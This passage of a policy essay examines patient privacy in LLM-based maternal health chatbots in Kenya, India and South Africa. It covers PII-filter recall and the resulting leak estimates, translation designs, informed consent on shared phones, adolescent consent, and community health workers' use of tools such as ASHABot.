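| GPT-4o, exact match | Rajgarhia and colleagues | Not tested | 0.534 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
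| RECAP, exact match | Rajgarhia and colleagues | Not tested | 0.628 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

All the figures measure recall. The second row gives the fairer comparison between languages, because the English figure in the first row comes from a different dataset. OpenAI reports no figures for Swahili or for Assamese, which is one of the three languages of *MATRI* (2026), a WhatsApp assistant for maternal health in India.

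Real messages are likely to be harder than these tests. Indian mothers' messages can be short, informal, written in Latin letters and mixed with English, according to *Script Gap* (2025). Short messages often lack the clues that Privacy Filter depends on. Even in English, it found 92% of phone numbers that followed a clue but only 32% of those that stood alone, and it found 41% of addresses that followed a clue. If a patient answers "Where do you live?" with only the name of her village, her message contains little to show that the name is an address.

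Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the same tool independently and found that names were its weakest category, with an average F1 of 0.40 against 0.78 for email addresses. Names vary more across cultures than email addresses do. On invented medical questions, the filter's recall was 0.82 but its precision was only 0.32. The precision figure is probably too low, because the dataset counted only details about the writer, so a correctly flagged relative's name was scored as a mistake.

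Large commercial LLMs do better, but using one through an API defeats much of the purpose, because the programme has to send patients' names to an outside company to have them removed. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five tools on 25 languages, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa, and included passages that mixed languages. Microsoft's rule-based tool Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive details, such as medical conditions and religion, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Newer LLMs may do better still.

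Extra training is a more practical improvement. When Zambare and colleagues retrained BERT on notes with names and addresses from several cultures, its recall rose above 99% for Hindi-style and Bengali-style details. It stayed above 99% when they left the culture being tested out of the training. This is encouraging for Kenya, although the notes were in English and software had generated the names. *Meddies-PII* (2026) describes a newer model for medical text that had F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.88 in one comparison and beat Privacy Filter in all twelve languages tested.

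A programme cannot rely on any of these figures for its own patients. It could have staff mark the identifying details in several hundred of its own messages and count how many the tool finds. If the tool found 285 of 300 details, its measured recall would be 95%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

### What the miss rates mean for 10,000 messages a day

PROMPTS, the Kenyan SMS service, receives 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Suppose a service of this size gets 10,000 messages, each with three identifying details, and the tool catches each detail with probability *r*, independently of the others. It catches all three with probability *r*³, so the share of messages that leak at least one is 1 − *r*³.

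| Recall | Share of messages that leak a detail | Messages a day, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 − 0.99³ = 3.0% | about 300 |
| 95% | 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% | about 1,430 |
| 80% | 1 − 0.80³ = 48.8% | 4,880 |

The last row is close to the result for Hausa. A tool that is 95% accurate would still let through more than 1,400 messages every day. A patient's risk also grows with each message she sends. If a woman sends ten such messages during her pregnancy, the chance that at least one detail gets through is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

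The independence assumption probably makes the daily totals too high. Tools tend to fail on whole messages, such as those full of slang or misspellings. In the extreme case where a tool finds either all three details or none, 500 messages would leak at 95% recall and 2,000 at 80%, but each would expose all three details. Many real messages also contain fewer than three details. Neema's first message, for example, contained no name, address or date.

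Some tools replace each name with a realistic false one, which keeps the sentence natural. This doesn't help with names the tool misses. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) tested Privacy Filter with three replacement methods on an ordinary computer. About 25% of the identifying details remained in the text with all three, because the filter missed the same ones each time.

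### What remains after the name is gone

With her phone number replaced by a code, Neema's first message would tell an outside company very little about who she is. Suppose that she then writes again, on a Thursday:

*I am Neema from Kisimani. I am 41 and due on 3 March. My husband drives the school bus. I have been bleeding since Tuesday.*

If a tool removes only her name, anyone in Kisimani could still trace the message to her, because she is married to the driver of the village's only school bus. Privacy Filter has no category for jobs or family relationships. Tools designed to find such indirect clues detect them less reliably than names and numbers. In *MultiGraSCCo* (2026), a test on medical text, a model scored an F1 of 0.94 in English for direct identifiers and 0.79 for indirect ones, with a similar gap in eight other languages.

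Removing everything that could identify her would make the answer worse, because several of the same details matter medically.

| Detail | How it helps identify her | What the model loses without it | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kisimani | Narrows the search to one village | How far she is from a hospital | "two hours from a hospital" |
| 41 | Few women in the village are pregnant at that age | A higher risk of complications | "over 35" |
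| Due on 3 March | Neighbours may know her due date | The stage of pregnancy, which affects the likely causes of bleeding | Weeks of pregnancy |
| Husband drives the school bus | Points to one family | Nothing | Delete it |
| Since Tuesday | Little on its own | How long she has been bleeding | "for two days" |

The safer wording keeps most of the medical meaning, but the programme's software must interpret the message accurately enough to produce that wording. Her HIV status must stay because it affects the advice. Zambare and colleagues also measured how much clinical information survived de-identification in long hospital notes. Most tools scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1, and Presidio scored 0.89. Long notes often repeat important facts, but in a message of five short sentences, one wrongly deleted phrase may be the only mention of a symptom.

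Another approach is to scramble messages by randomly replacing words with related ones. Filienko, Nizar and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Tuberculosis Care*, built a chatbot for Spanish-speaking tuberculosis patients and gave the LLM earlier patients' messages as examples of good conversations. They scrambled these messages to protect the patients who wrote them. A setting called epsilon controlled the amount of change, with lower values giving more privacy. The chatbot's Argentinian Spanish got worse at lower values, but its medical accuracy showed no clear pattern. Experts rated accuracy 4.4 out of 5 at the strictest setting, 2.6 at the next and between 4.0 and 4.6 at the others. This was a small test on stored examples. Scrambling a live message would be much more dangerous, because a word related to "bleeding" might not describe an emergency.

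The same team also tried examples that clinicians had written without using any real patient's details, and these scored 4.0. For most programmes, using such examples is the simpler choice.

### Translating locally or not at all

A programme can avoid the ordering problem by running a translation model on its own server. It translates Neema's message into English there, removes identifying details with an English-language tool, and sends only the result to the outside LLM. The names never reach a translation company, and the removal tool is used on the language it handles best.

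Translation quality is the weak point, especially in smaller languages. Kariuki, Muguro and Maina, in *Multilingual Health Large Language Model(LLM) for Low Resource Kenyan Languages*, trained a model to translate from English into Kikuyu. They give no accuracy figure and were still planning to collect health data. Part of their training text came from JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witness publications, which is unlikely to cover many symptoms. A service would also need to translate from Kikuyu into English to understand the patient's question.

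Translations by large commercial models also need checking. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate medical questions and answers into Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. The researchers gave the model ten sample translations, had it correct its own spelling in a second pass, and inspected the output by hand while they refined their instructions. There is no time to inspect translations by hand when a chatbot replies within seconds.

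A small translation error can reverse the meaning of a message. In Swahili, *natumia dawa* means "I am taking medicine" and *situmii dawa* means "I am not taking medicine". If the translation loses the negative, the LLM may give a sensible answer to the wrong question, and the patient has no way to notice. Translating both the message and the reply adds to the risk. If each translation preserved the important meaning 95% of the time, and errors were independent, both would be right in only about 90% of exchanges. Nobody appears to have measured how often such errors harm users of health chatbots.

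The other option is a model that works directly in the patient's language. Jacaranda Health, which runs PROMPTS, built UlizaLlama by training Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 in Swahili and then on more than a million health questions and answers. IDRC, a Canadian development funder that helped pay for the work, describes UlizaLlama as the first LLM for health in Swahili. AWS, which sells computing to Jacaranda, reports that the model can respond to 70% of the questions PROMPTS receives, such as routine ones about diet and exercise. That figure doesn't measure how many questions the model answers correctly.

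| Design | Outside companies that receive the text | Language in which the tool looks for names | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside translation, then outside LLM | Translation company and LLM provider | English, after translation | The translation company receives every name |
| Names removed first, then outside translation and LLM | Both, but without the details the tool found | The patient's own | The tool misses more |
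| Local translation, then outside LLM | LLM provider, without the details the tool found | English | Translation quality is often unmeasured |
| Outside LLM used directly in Swahili | LLM provider | Swahili, if the programme uses a tool at all | The tool misses more |
| The programme's own Swahili LLM | The hosting company, if the server is rented | None needed to answer a question | The programme must check the answers itself |

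For Swahili, using a capable LLM directly is usually better than adding a translation company, because one fewer company receives the message and there is no separate translation step to introduce errors. Running its own model gives the programme the most privacy, if it can afford the hardware and the model's answers are good enough. For a language like Kikuyu, where there are no published results on health questions for either the translation or the model, the software could sort messages and a nurse who speaks the language could write the replies.

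Every programme should check the original message for emergencies before any software translates it or removes details. Jacaranda's first AI system, introduced in 2019, already sorted texts by urgency. A nurse who opens Neema's thread should see the Swahili words Neema typed, with her name and village, because the nurse may have to send someone to find her.

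## Can patients give meaningful consent?

No tool removes every identifying detail, so a programme may ask its patients to accept the remaining risk. The ODPC's *Guidance Notes for Processing Children's Data* (2025) define consent as a free, specific, informed and unmistakable sign of a person's wishes, given through a statement or a clear action. Neema can write a short message in Swahili but would struggle with a page of legal English, and the other parts of valid consent are difficult for her too.

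| Requirement | What the patient needs | The difficulty for Neema |
|---|---|---|
| Information | To know who receives her words, where, and for how long | The programme may not name its suppliers |
| Understanding | An explanation she can follow and remember | The terms are long and may be in English |
| Free choice | To be able to refuse without losing care | She has no other source of advice nearby |
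| Specific purpose | A separate question for each use | One tap may cover advice, research and AI training |
| Withdrawal | A way to stop and have her messages deleted | Her husband may see the request, and the programme does not control every copy |

### What three services ask at sign-up

MomConnect is South Africa's national messaging service for pregnant women and new mothers. The Department of Health's *Welcome to MomConnect* (2025) describes how a woman joins. A nurse confirms the pregnancy and gives her a six-digit clinic code. She sends "join" on WhatsApp or dials a short code, then answers a few questions about her pregnancy. The service adds the pregnancy to a national database, registers her and starts sending weekly messages. The leaflet lists no consent step, although one of the questions may ask for consent.

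Language also limits which channel a woman can choose. According to the South African Department of Health's *How does it work?*, the WhatsApp messages are in English, while the SMS messages come in any of the country's 11 languages. A woman who reads only isiZulu therefore has to use SMS, which mobile phone companies can read.

More than 200,000 women in Assam, India, had joined the askNivi WhatsApp chatbot by August 2025. Munjral, Rawat and colleagues describe the sign-up process in *Chat-Based Decision Support System for the Maternal Health Journey in Assam, India*. A woman opens the chatbot in WhatsApp by clicking on a social media advertisement or scanning a code at a clinic. She accepts the terms and conditions, gives basic details about herself, then enters her due date and preferred provider. A nurse can help her only if she joins at a clinic. The researchers also plan to analyse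 de-identified data from every woman who uses the chatbot, but the sign-up steps don't include a separate question about this.

In Kenya, Jacaranda Health's PROMPTS enrols women at public clinics or through community health workers. A woman gives her phone number, due date and preferred language, according to Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Jacaranda Health's *Data Protection Policy* (2024) commits it to obtaining informed consent before collecting any data. A mother who cannot read may consent by voice recording or thumbprint after a clear explanation, which is much better than tapping a screen.

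The policy is less clear about what the data will be used for. It allows Jacaranda to use them to provide its services and improve maternal and newborn care, and to share them with "trusted third parties" that it does not name. It does not mention AI. Yet Jacaranda's technology director said in Citizen Digital's *PROMPTS* that the organisation trains its model on mothers' questions to teach it tone and empathy. Jacaranda could argue that a better chatbot is better maternal care, but few mothers would guess from the policy that their questions are used this way. Mothers would also benefit from knowing whether their messages go to a foreign model provider. They might not, since MIT Solve, which supports social enterprises, describes the system as based on Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, which organisations can run on their own servers.

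Women are not told at any of these sign-up steps whether an outside AI company will receive their words. SMS health services had similar problems before LLMs. Privacy International's *The use of SMS in the delivery of reproductive and maternal healthcare* found it unclear how the services it reviewed had obtained meaningful consent, and found no information on how long they kept data.

Consent forms also commonly combine several purposes. The *Patient Data Consent Form* of Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, covers checks on a patient's recovery, requests for feedback and product news. Patients can opt out later. PwC Kenya advises that a recorded spoken "yes" can count as consent in Kenya, but that agreement buried in long, unread terms cannot. When a health worker types in a patient's details, the patient may never see any terms.

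### Do spoken explanations, pictures and videos help?

Researchers have tested ways of explaining consent in several low-income settings, but for medical trials rather than chatbots. *A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia* (Afolabi, McGrath and colleagues, 2015) reports a study of 311 adults who were joining a malaria trial, more than three-quarters of whom had no formal education. One group, chosen at random, watched a 19-minute video in Mandinka, Fula or Wolof, with acted scenes and animations. The other heard field staff interpret an English information sheet aloud. The median comprehension score was 64% with the video and 40% without it.

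Palmeirim, Mohammed and colleagues (2021) studied 604 parents and guardians on Pemba Island in Tanzania whose children were eligible for a trial of deworming tablets (*Evaluation of two communication tools, slideshow and theater, to improve participants' understanding*). All had been sent a form in Swahili. Those who had only the form averaged 4.41 out of 10 on questions testing their understanding, and those who had also attended a spoken session averaged 6.83. Adding a slideshow or a play made no clear difference.

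Two more African studies found little advantage in video. *Acceptability and effectiveness of a study information video* (Mwaturura, Simms and colleagues, 2025) compared a video with a paper sheet among 921 people aged 18 to 24 in Zimbabwe. Both groups scored 25.4 out of 30, but researchers usually read the sheet aloud, and about nine in ten participants had reached secondary school. *Optimising informed consent for participants in a randomised controlled trial* (Ditai, Kanyago and colleagues, 2018) tested a reading, a picture flip chart and a video with 30 pregnant women in rural Uganda. It found no significant difference in understanding, but with so few participants it could have missed a real one. Most of the women preferred the pictures.

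The human voice seems to matter more than the pictures. The Gambian video may have done well because it gave everyone the same careful wording in their own language, while field staff had to translate from English as they spoke. A programme with little money should therefore start with a short, well-tested script in the local language that a nurse can read aloud.

High average scores can hide poor understanding of privacy. On Pemba, 99% of those who attended a spoken session knew that taking part was their decision. Only 18% to 27% knew that they could withdraw later, and 24% to 36% knew who could see their child's information. Interviewers counted only unprompted answers, so some people may have known more. But when interviewers offered multiple-choice answers to 29 people who had not answered the question about withdrawing, none chose the right one.

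The Gambian results on leaving a trial early were more encouraging. In focus groups, most people who had heard the standard explanation thought it morally wrong to leave early. Most who had seen the video thought they were free to leave, including one who had previously believed that "our doctors will be angry if we leave". But the researchers projected that, as people forgot the explanation, the typical score would fall to half its original level after 67 days with the video and 41 days without it. Neema may use her service for nine months or more, so it would need to repeat the explanation several times.

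### Consent on a phone that other people use

Even a woman who understands the terms may be unable to keep her answer private. *Privacy is not for me, it's for those rich women* (Sambasivan, Checkley and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews and focus groups with 199 women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. Relatives often borrowed the women's phones and expected to look through them. The women protected themselves by locking the phone or particular apps, deleting content, using private modes or avoiding some uses. A lock can provoke questions in a family that expects openness, so some women deleted single items and left the rest visible.

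The study was qualitative, so it doesn't show how common each habit is among women. Sharing devices is common, though. IFMR LEAD, an Indian research organisation, cites a 2023 report in which women made up 77% of India's shared-device users. Gopichandran, Subramaniam and Thiagesan (2023) reviewed 58 papers in *Ethical issues in m-Health applications in community health work in India* and warn that rural households often have only one phone, which usually belongs to a man. They suggest giving sensitive information in person.

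A consent message can therefore expose a patient to the very risk it is meant to explain, that someone else who uses the phone will see it. The Internet Democracy Project, an Indian research group, quotes an account of women facing domestic violence who are nervous about calling helplines because the number stays on the family phone and the next user can call it back. A text that begins "Welcome to the HIV support service" would be just as revealing. The programme also cannot tell who pressed "I agree", because the reply comes from Neema's number whether she or her husband sent it.

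Meeting in person does not guarantee privacy either. In the Ugandan study, relatives or others from the household were present when researchers explained the trial to 18 of the 30 women. A nurse who sees Neema alone at an antenatal visit could ask her whether anyone else reads her phone and which words the service should avoid.

### A menstrual health chatbot in Pakistan

The clearest example of the gap between a consent form and an LLM service comes from Lahore. *Designing Around Stigma* (Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) describes a WhatsApp chatbot on menstrual health, built with help from college students and a gynaecologist. Thirteen women aged 18 to 22 exchanged 403 messages with it over two weeks, and the researchers then interviewed each of them.

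The women valued the privacy the chatbot gave them. They asked it about pregnancy, infections and other subjects that had not come up in earlier group workshops with students. One said it was hard to question a doctor in front of her mother but easy to ask the chatbot.

Six of the women shared a phone, four with their mother and two with a sister. One archived the chat, one deleted messages as soon as she read them, and one deleted the chat when the study ended. The other three kept the chat because the only other person who used the phone was a female relative. The chatbot had no privacy features of its own for shared phones, so the women had to rely on WhatsApp's.

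One participant wanted to know who might read her questions. The researchers reminded her that, according to the consent form, only the research team would have access. This was true of the people monitoring the chats if the team included the doctor who worked with it, but the reassurance did not mention the companies that handled her messages. Each message went through WhatsApp's Cloud API to the researchers' own server, which passed it to OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT-4o model wrote the answer, and OpenAI's software managed the conversation threads. Other parts of the form may have mentioned these companies.

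The omission mattered because she said she would adjust her questions to the gender of whoever read them. She was comfortable with the researchers because they were women. Thirteen students cannot represent Pakistani women, and no message is known to have leaked. But these were educated adults in a study with an ethics review and a research team they could question, and at least one of them was still not fully informed.

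### What withdrawal can and cannot undo

Withdrawing consent stops future use of a patient's data but does not by itself delete existing copies. An instruction such as "send STOP to leave" often only ends the messages.

| Copy of Neema's message | What can happen after she withdraws |
|---|---|
| Thread on the phone | It stays until someone deletes it by hand |
| WhatsApp Cloud API | Meta deletes it within 30 days |
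| Programme's database | The programme can delete it, though backups may last longer |
| LLM provider's logs | They usually expire after 30 days, unless a court orders otherwise |
| Text collected for training | The programme can remove it, if it can still tell which messages are hers |
| Trained model | Nobody can simply delete her message from it |
| Published totals | They stay, but should not identify her |

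Training slightly changes millions or billions of numbers inside a model, and no single number contains Neema's message. The dependable way to remove the message's influence is to retrain the model without it. Researchers are developing faster methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is hard to prove that these remove all of a text's influence.

De-identification can make it harder to withdraw consent. If a programme destroys the link between Neema's number and her messages before training, it protects her from anyone who steals the training file, but it can no longer find her messages if she asks to have them removed. One solution is to keep the link in a separate, locked file until training begins, and to tell patients the date after which removal will be impossible. A programme that rebuilds its model every six months, using only messages from people who still consent, could honour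 a withdrawal within six months.

The Western Cape Government in South Africa tells people that their rights to withdraw consent or object are limited, and that it may be unable to provide services if they do not give their information. This frankness is better than promising complete deletion, but the warning shows how little choice a person has when she needs the service.

### Adolescents and parental consent

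The ODPC defines a child as anyone under 18, and consent for a child as explicit permission from a parent or guardian. It also wants organisations to let parents quickly see their children's data and revoke consent. These rules make sense for a game that collects children's locations, but if a 16-year-old asks a chatbot whether she might be pregnant, they could let a parent she is afraid to tell see her question.

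Many users of maternal health services are this young, and the youngest woman in the Ugandan consent study was 15. *Know Your Digital Health Rights* (2026), a guide from the Kenyan health-rights organisation KELIN, tells young people that the law protects their privacy when they look for health services online. A girl who reads it could reasonably expect that nobody will ask her father for consent.

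Relying on a lawful basis other than consent may not remove the need for a parent's permission, because the ODPC treats that permission as an additional safeguard. There are two better arguments for proceeding without it. First, the guidance puts the child's best interests, including her survival and protection, above other considerations. Second, Kenya's Data Protection Act may exempt a service that exclusively provides counselling or child protection to a child, although a general maternal health chatbot might not meet that condition. A programme should therefore ask the ODPC for written advice before it opens the service to under-18s, and should never contact a parent automatically.

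Strict age checks carry a similar danger. Asking for a national ID would link a girl's name to her question, and asking only for her age would encourage her to lie. A safer design would give general information about contraception, pregnancy tests and where to find a youth clinic without asking for a name or storing the conversation. WhatsApp would still give the programme her phone number, which the programme could delete after replying. Nobody appears to have measured how many adolescents parental consent rules keep away from health chatbots, but there is reason to expect some harm because many adolescents use a chatbot specifically to avoid asking at home.

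### Should programmes rely on consent at all?

Supporters of better-designed consent can argue that only the patient knows how disclosure would harm her. A programme might consider a clinic's name harmless when a woman hiding from a violent husband would not. The Gambian and Pemba trials show that people with little schooling can learn much more when someone explains things properly. Phone design could also improve. *Everyone Has Some Personal Stuff* (Ahmed, Haque and colleagues, 2019) proposed a design for shared phones in Bangladesh with one account for content the owner is willing to share and another for content she wants to keep private.

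The obvious objection to answering each patient's questions is the time it takes. In the Gambia, questions and answers added 32 minutes on average. Doing the same for all 201,813 women on askNivi would take about 108,000 hours, or a year's work for 60 full-time staff at 1,800 hours each. But a chatbot is simpler to explain than a drug trial, and a five-minute conversation with each woman would take about 16,800 hours. Divided among the 210 clinics and hospitals that had joined the project, that is 80 hours each over more than two years, which seems manageable. These conversations would not reach the women who join through an advertisement.

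For critics of consent, a more serious problem than lack of time is that Neema cannot negotiate with OpenAI or Meta, inspect their logs or find another service, even if she understands everything. The programme can at least choose its suppliers and limit its own use of her data, but asking her to agree makes the risk look like her decision. *Compute Reality of Artificial Intelligence in Global Health LMICs* (Vota, 2026) describes a "click through problem" in which people accept long terms because the alternative is no service. Vota sees the same problem when a health worker reads out consent wording in a busy clinic.

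On this view, programmes should delete messages early, bar suppliers from reusing them and submit to outside checks, whatever the patient agrees to. They could also rely on another lawful basis instead of consent where one fits. Penda Health's *Patient Data Notice*, for example, lets emergency care take priority over asking for consent to a disclosure. Living Goods' *Safeguarding Health Data Rights in Kenya's Digital Health Transformation Journey* describes a community health programme that assesses privacy risks before and during its work, and whose health workers help rural communities take part in audits.

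Supporters of consent can reasonably reply that limits protect patients only if someone enforces them. Two weeks after CarePay discovered the M-TIBA theft, nobody had told the patients. Governments may also want the data for themselves. Vota recounts how Kenya's High Court suspended the data-sharing parts of a health agreement with the United States after a consumer group sued. If a ministry can declare a use to be in the public interest, a patient who objects may have no say.

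The critics are right that a woman who needs an answer tonight cannot protect herself by reading the terms of the basic service, so limits on data use should apply to everyone. Consent works better for optional uses such as AI training, research and marketing, because she can refuse them and still get the same care. Vota also wants contracts to forbid suppliers from training on health data without explicit consent.

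### A consent message for Neema

Neema's first message was about bleeding, so the programme should get her help before it asks her to agree to anything. Suppose that it uses OpenAI's API and keeps messages for 90 days. Once she is safe, it could send her this in Swahili, and a nurse could go through it with her at her next visit:

> A computer program writes some of our answers. Our nurses can read your messages. Two American companies, Meta and OpenAI, also handle them and usually delete their copies within 30 days. We delete ours after 90 days. Anyone who opens this phone can read this chat. Reply 1 to agree. Reply 2 to have only a nurse answer you, which may take until tomorrow. Send 3 at any time and we will delete our copy. We will not use your messages to train AI unless you agree to that separately.

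The message names the companies, keeps training separate and accurately states what the programme can delete, but it still doesn't meet the requirement of free choice. If Neema refuses to share her data with OpenAI, she may have to wait a day for an answer, and if she refuses to share it with Meta, she cannot use the WhatsApp service. The nearest hospital is hours away, so she will probably press 1 whatever she thinks of the terms.

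## Who is responsible when a community health worker uses a chatbot?

Suppose that, instead of texting the programme, Neema tells a community health worker that she is pregnant, has HIV and is bleeding, and the worker types a question about her into a chatbot. Neema sees no consent message or notice in a chat window, so she won't know that anyone consulted a chatbot unless the worker mentions it.

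The phone number in the log is now the worker's, so replacing it with a code does little to protect Neema's privacy if the worker types her name. Even without a name, the number narrows the search to the people the worker visits. In India, a worker typically visits about 1,000 people, few enough for a pregnancy and an HIV status to identify one woman.

### ASHABot in Rajasthan

India relies on nearly a million Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), women who visit mothers and children in their own communities. They are officially volunteers but are paid by the task, and they start with three to four weeks of training. Their supervisors, auxiliary nurse-midwives (ANMs), train for 18 months, and each oversees ASHAs in several villages. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot that answers ASHAs' questions. Microsoft Research developed the chatbot with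 Khushi Baby, an Indian non-profit.

An ASHA asks her question in Hindi, by text or voice. ASHABot translates it into English, and OpenAI's GPT-4 answers it from a doctor-curated collection of government guidelines and training manuals. If the collection contains no answer, ASHABot replies "I don't know" and asks several ANMs. When at least three agree, it combines their replies into one answer for the ASHA. Doctors on the team approve new material before it is added to the collection.

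The field study ran for 107 days in 2024 in Salumbar district, with 20 ASHAs and 15 ANMs. The ASHAs sent 1,761 messages. Of these, 1,040 were follow-up questions that ASHABot suggested and the ASHAs tapped, which would rarely add anything about a particular patient. The ASHAs wrote the other 721 themselves, so those were more likely to include patients' details. Many questions were general, such as what to do if a pregnant woman is HIV-positive, but others seem to concern a particular person. One was about a child with jaundice, and another was about what Priyanka should do after a fight with her husband. Priyanka may be an invented name, but if it is real, anyone who knew which ASHA had asked could probably find her.

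Several groups could read such a question. The research team, which included Khushi Baby staff, analysed the logs and could see how much each ASHA had written. WhatsApp carried the messages, and GPT-4 processed the text. When ASHABot had no answer, ANMs could also read the question, and they received the ASHA's original recording if she had spoken it.

ASHABot forwarded 264 questions to ANMs, the ASHAs' local supervisors, in this way. ANMs agreed to look at a question 1,491 times, or between five and six times per question, but they reached a consensus on only 19 questions. Those answers took more than two days on average, and by then the ASHAs had usually found the answer elsewhere. Letting the ASHA decide whether to forward a question would have been better for privacy, and she would have lost very little.

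### The worker's privacy and the patient's

For the ASHAs themselves, asking the chatbot was often more private than asking a supervisor or doctor. Supervisors had scolded some of them for not knowing basic facts, and one found it impossible to ask a male doctor about vaginal discharge. They could ask ASHABot such questions without embarrassment.

But the worker's privacy can conflict with the patient's interests. At a crowded vaccination session, one ASHA gave two babies each other's vaccines. She asked ASHABot, which told her she could give the missed vaccine the following month, and she felt relieved. The advice may well have been right, but the babies' parents and the ASHA's supervisor had reason to know about the mistake, and her account doesn't mention anyone telling them.

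A few ASHAs thought that Khushi Baby was monitoring their questions, because it had monitored their use of other apps. One typed a question about menstruation and deleted it, believing that the male field worker who had introduced her to ASHABot would read it. Another wanted to ask about domestic violence but feared that a leak would harm the woman's family and that she herself would be questioned. She did not ask, which protected the woman but also left her without advice.

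Ramjee and colleagues built ASHABot to help ASHAs learn, not to grade them, so they treated the fear of monitoring as a misconception and corrected it in the interviews. But the ASHA who worried about domestic violence was right that her question would be "in the records", and a supervisor who had worked with her for years might recognise her voice. If programme managers want honest questions, they should tell workers exactly who can open the logs and promise not to use them for appraisal.

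Patients had no comparable protection. The ASHAs joined by tapping "Yes" on a welcome message, but the study describes no consent from the people they asked about. Going without patient consent is reasonable when an ASHA uses the chatbot like a handbook, for example to check what counts as low blood pressure in pregnancy, but much harder to justify when she describes a woman she has just visited.

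Some patients knew a chatbot was involved. One ASHA showed two women ASHABot's answer about a contraceptive injection, and both came for the injection the next morning. Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers* reports that ASHAs often play the spoken replies aloud for patients. This helps a woman who can't read, but her mother-in-law may overhear. The ASHAs' children also used some of the phones. 869 ASHAs had joined by the time of Microsoft's account, and the long-term goal is to reach all one million.

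*We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a study of AI role-play training for ASHAs, recommends separate consent before anyone uses such a system with clients, and its ethics statement treats informed refusal as a legitimate outcome. But clients may find it hard to refuse. For *More work for ASHAs?*, Jamison, Ganjoo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 health workers in the slums of Varanasi. One, who worked at a childcare and nutrition centre, said she told families she would withhold their government food ration if they missed a vaccination. A mother who depends on that worker for food is unlikely to object to her using a chatbot. Workers should therefore leave names and other unnecessary details out of what they type, whether or not the patient has agreed.

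A programme may not know who a message is about. *SIM-UT* (2026) includes a South African chatbot about hearing loss whose users are teachers, parents, caregivers and community health workers. Its operator could ask users at the start whether the question is about themselves, their child or someone in their care, and show those asking about someone in their care a reminder to leave out names.

### WhatsApp groups and personal accounts

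Unlike the ASHABot study, much of the digital communication between Indian health workers takes place without a research team or an ethics review. *From Peer Support to Program Supervision* (2025) draws on interviews and focus groups with 81 health workers and officials in Muzaffarpur, Bihar, in 2023. The participants used WhatsApp groups for daily reports, advice and instructions, partly because the official apps were slow or broken. One worker said that colleagues shared patients' photos and personal details "without asking", and that nobody had made clear what was allowed. The researchers did not interview patients or examine the messages, so they could not tell how often this happened or whether it harmed anyone.

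Supervisors also used the same groups to watch the workers. Officials asked for photographs as proof of meetings and home visits, and used read receipts to see who was paying attention. Workers called this *nigrani*, or surveillance. A photograph taken to prove a home visit may also show the patient.

Location tracking has a similar effect. New Lines Magazine's *India's Digital Health Push Is Overworking Its Front-Line Women* reports that officials in Haryana asked ASHAs to install an app that recorded their movements all day. More than 20,000 protested in June 2021, and the authorities eventually withdrew the app. ASHAs in parts of Maharashtra still had to confirm their location several times a day, and workers in Telangana protested against GPS tracking in 2025. A detailed record of an ASHA's movements could show which houses she visits repeatedly, and neighbours or officials might guess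 why.

Most Indian states do not give ASHAs phones, so patients' details often end up on a personal or family device. A trainer in Bihar told New Lines Magazine that sons or husbands often fill in the complicated forms for ASHAs who struggle to read. Many of these women would need better training and simpler apps to follow a rule that only the ASHA may see the data.

Nobody appears to have measured how often health workers in poorer countries put patients' details into consumer chatbots. The closest figure comes from *Health Professional Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence During Clinical Placements*, in which 37 of 204 student users said they had entered a patient's name, ID or address at least once. Another 11 said they might have done so by accident, for a total of 23.5%. Some students may have been reluctant to admit it. Nearly half had entered real medical data, with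 or without identifying details. These were students on placement, so the figure may not apply to an ASHA or a Kenyan community health worker.

Other studies show that health workers use AI, but don't measure how much patient data this exposes. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, doctors, nurses and community health extension workers in Lagos answered common health questions with ChatGPT in March 2024, using their own phones and OpenAI accounts. The questions were set for the experiment, but a worker who used the same account for a real patient could send OpenAI that patient's details. The 58 Bangladeshi doctors in *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Bangladeshi Doctors* used AI more for study and research, which carry less risk, than for patient care. *ChatGPT in healthcare*, a survey mostly of health professionals in Ecuador, recommends clear institutional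 rules on patient data rather than a blanket ban. That seems right, because a ban is hard to enforce on a worker's own phone and may lead her to hide her use of AI.

### Legal roles in four arrangements

The table shows who is likely to decide how the data are used (the controller) and who is likely to handle them on the controller's behalf (the processor) in four common arrangements. These roles depend on the country's law and on who makes the decisions in practice.

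| Arrangement | Likely controller | Likely processor | Does medical confidentiality bind an unlicensed worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ministry's tool | The ministry | The LLM provider, the hosting company and any charity that runs the tool on the ministry's instructions | Usually through the ministry's rules or her agreement with it, not through a professional licence |
| A charity's tool | The charity, perhaps jointly with a ministry or research partner | The LLM provider and the hosting company | Through the charity's rules or her agreement with it, if they include such a duty |
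| A worker's own ChatGPT account | The worker or her employer for sending the data, and OpenAI for its own later uses | Probably none acting for the health service | Any duty she already has still applies, but OpenAI has made no agreement with the health service |
| A patient who asks a consumer chatbot | The chatbot company | The company's own suppliers | No worker is involved, and the company usually owes no medical duty |

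Responsibility is clearest when a ministry provides the tool. The ministry chooses the suppliers and tells the workers what the tool is for, so it should answer for a leak even if a supplier made the mistake. An ASHA who follows the ministry's instructions acts on its behalf and would not normally be a separate controller.

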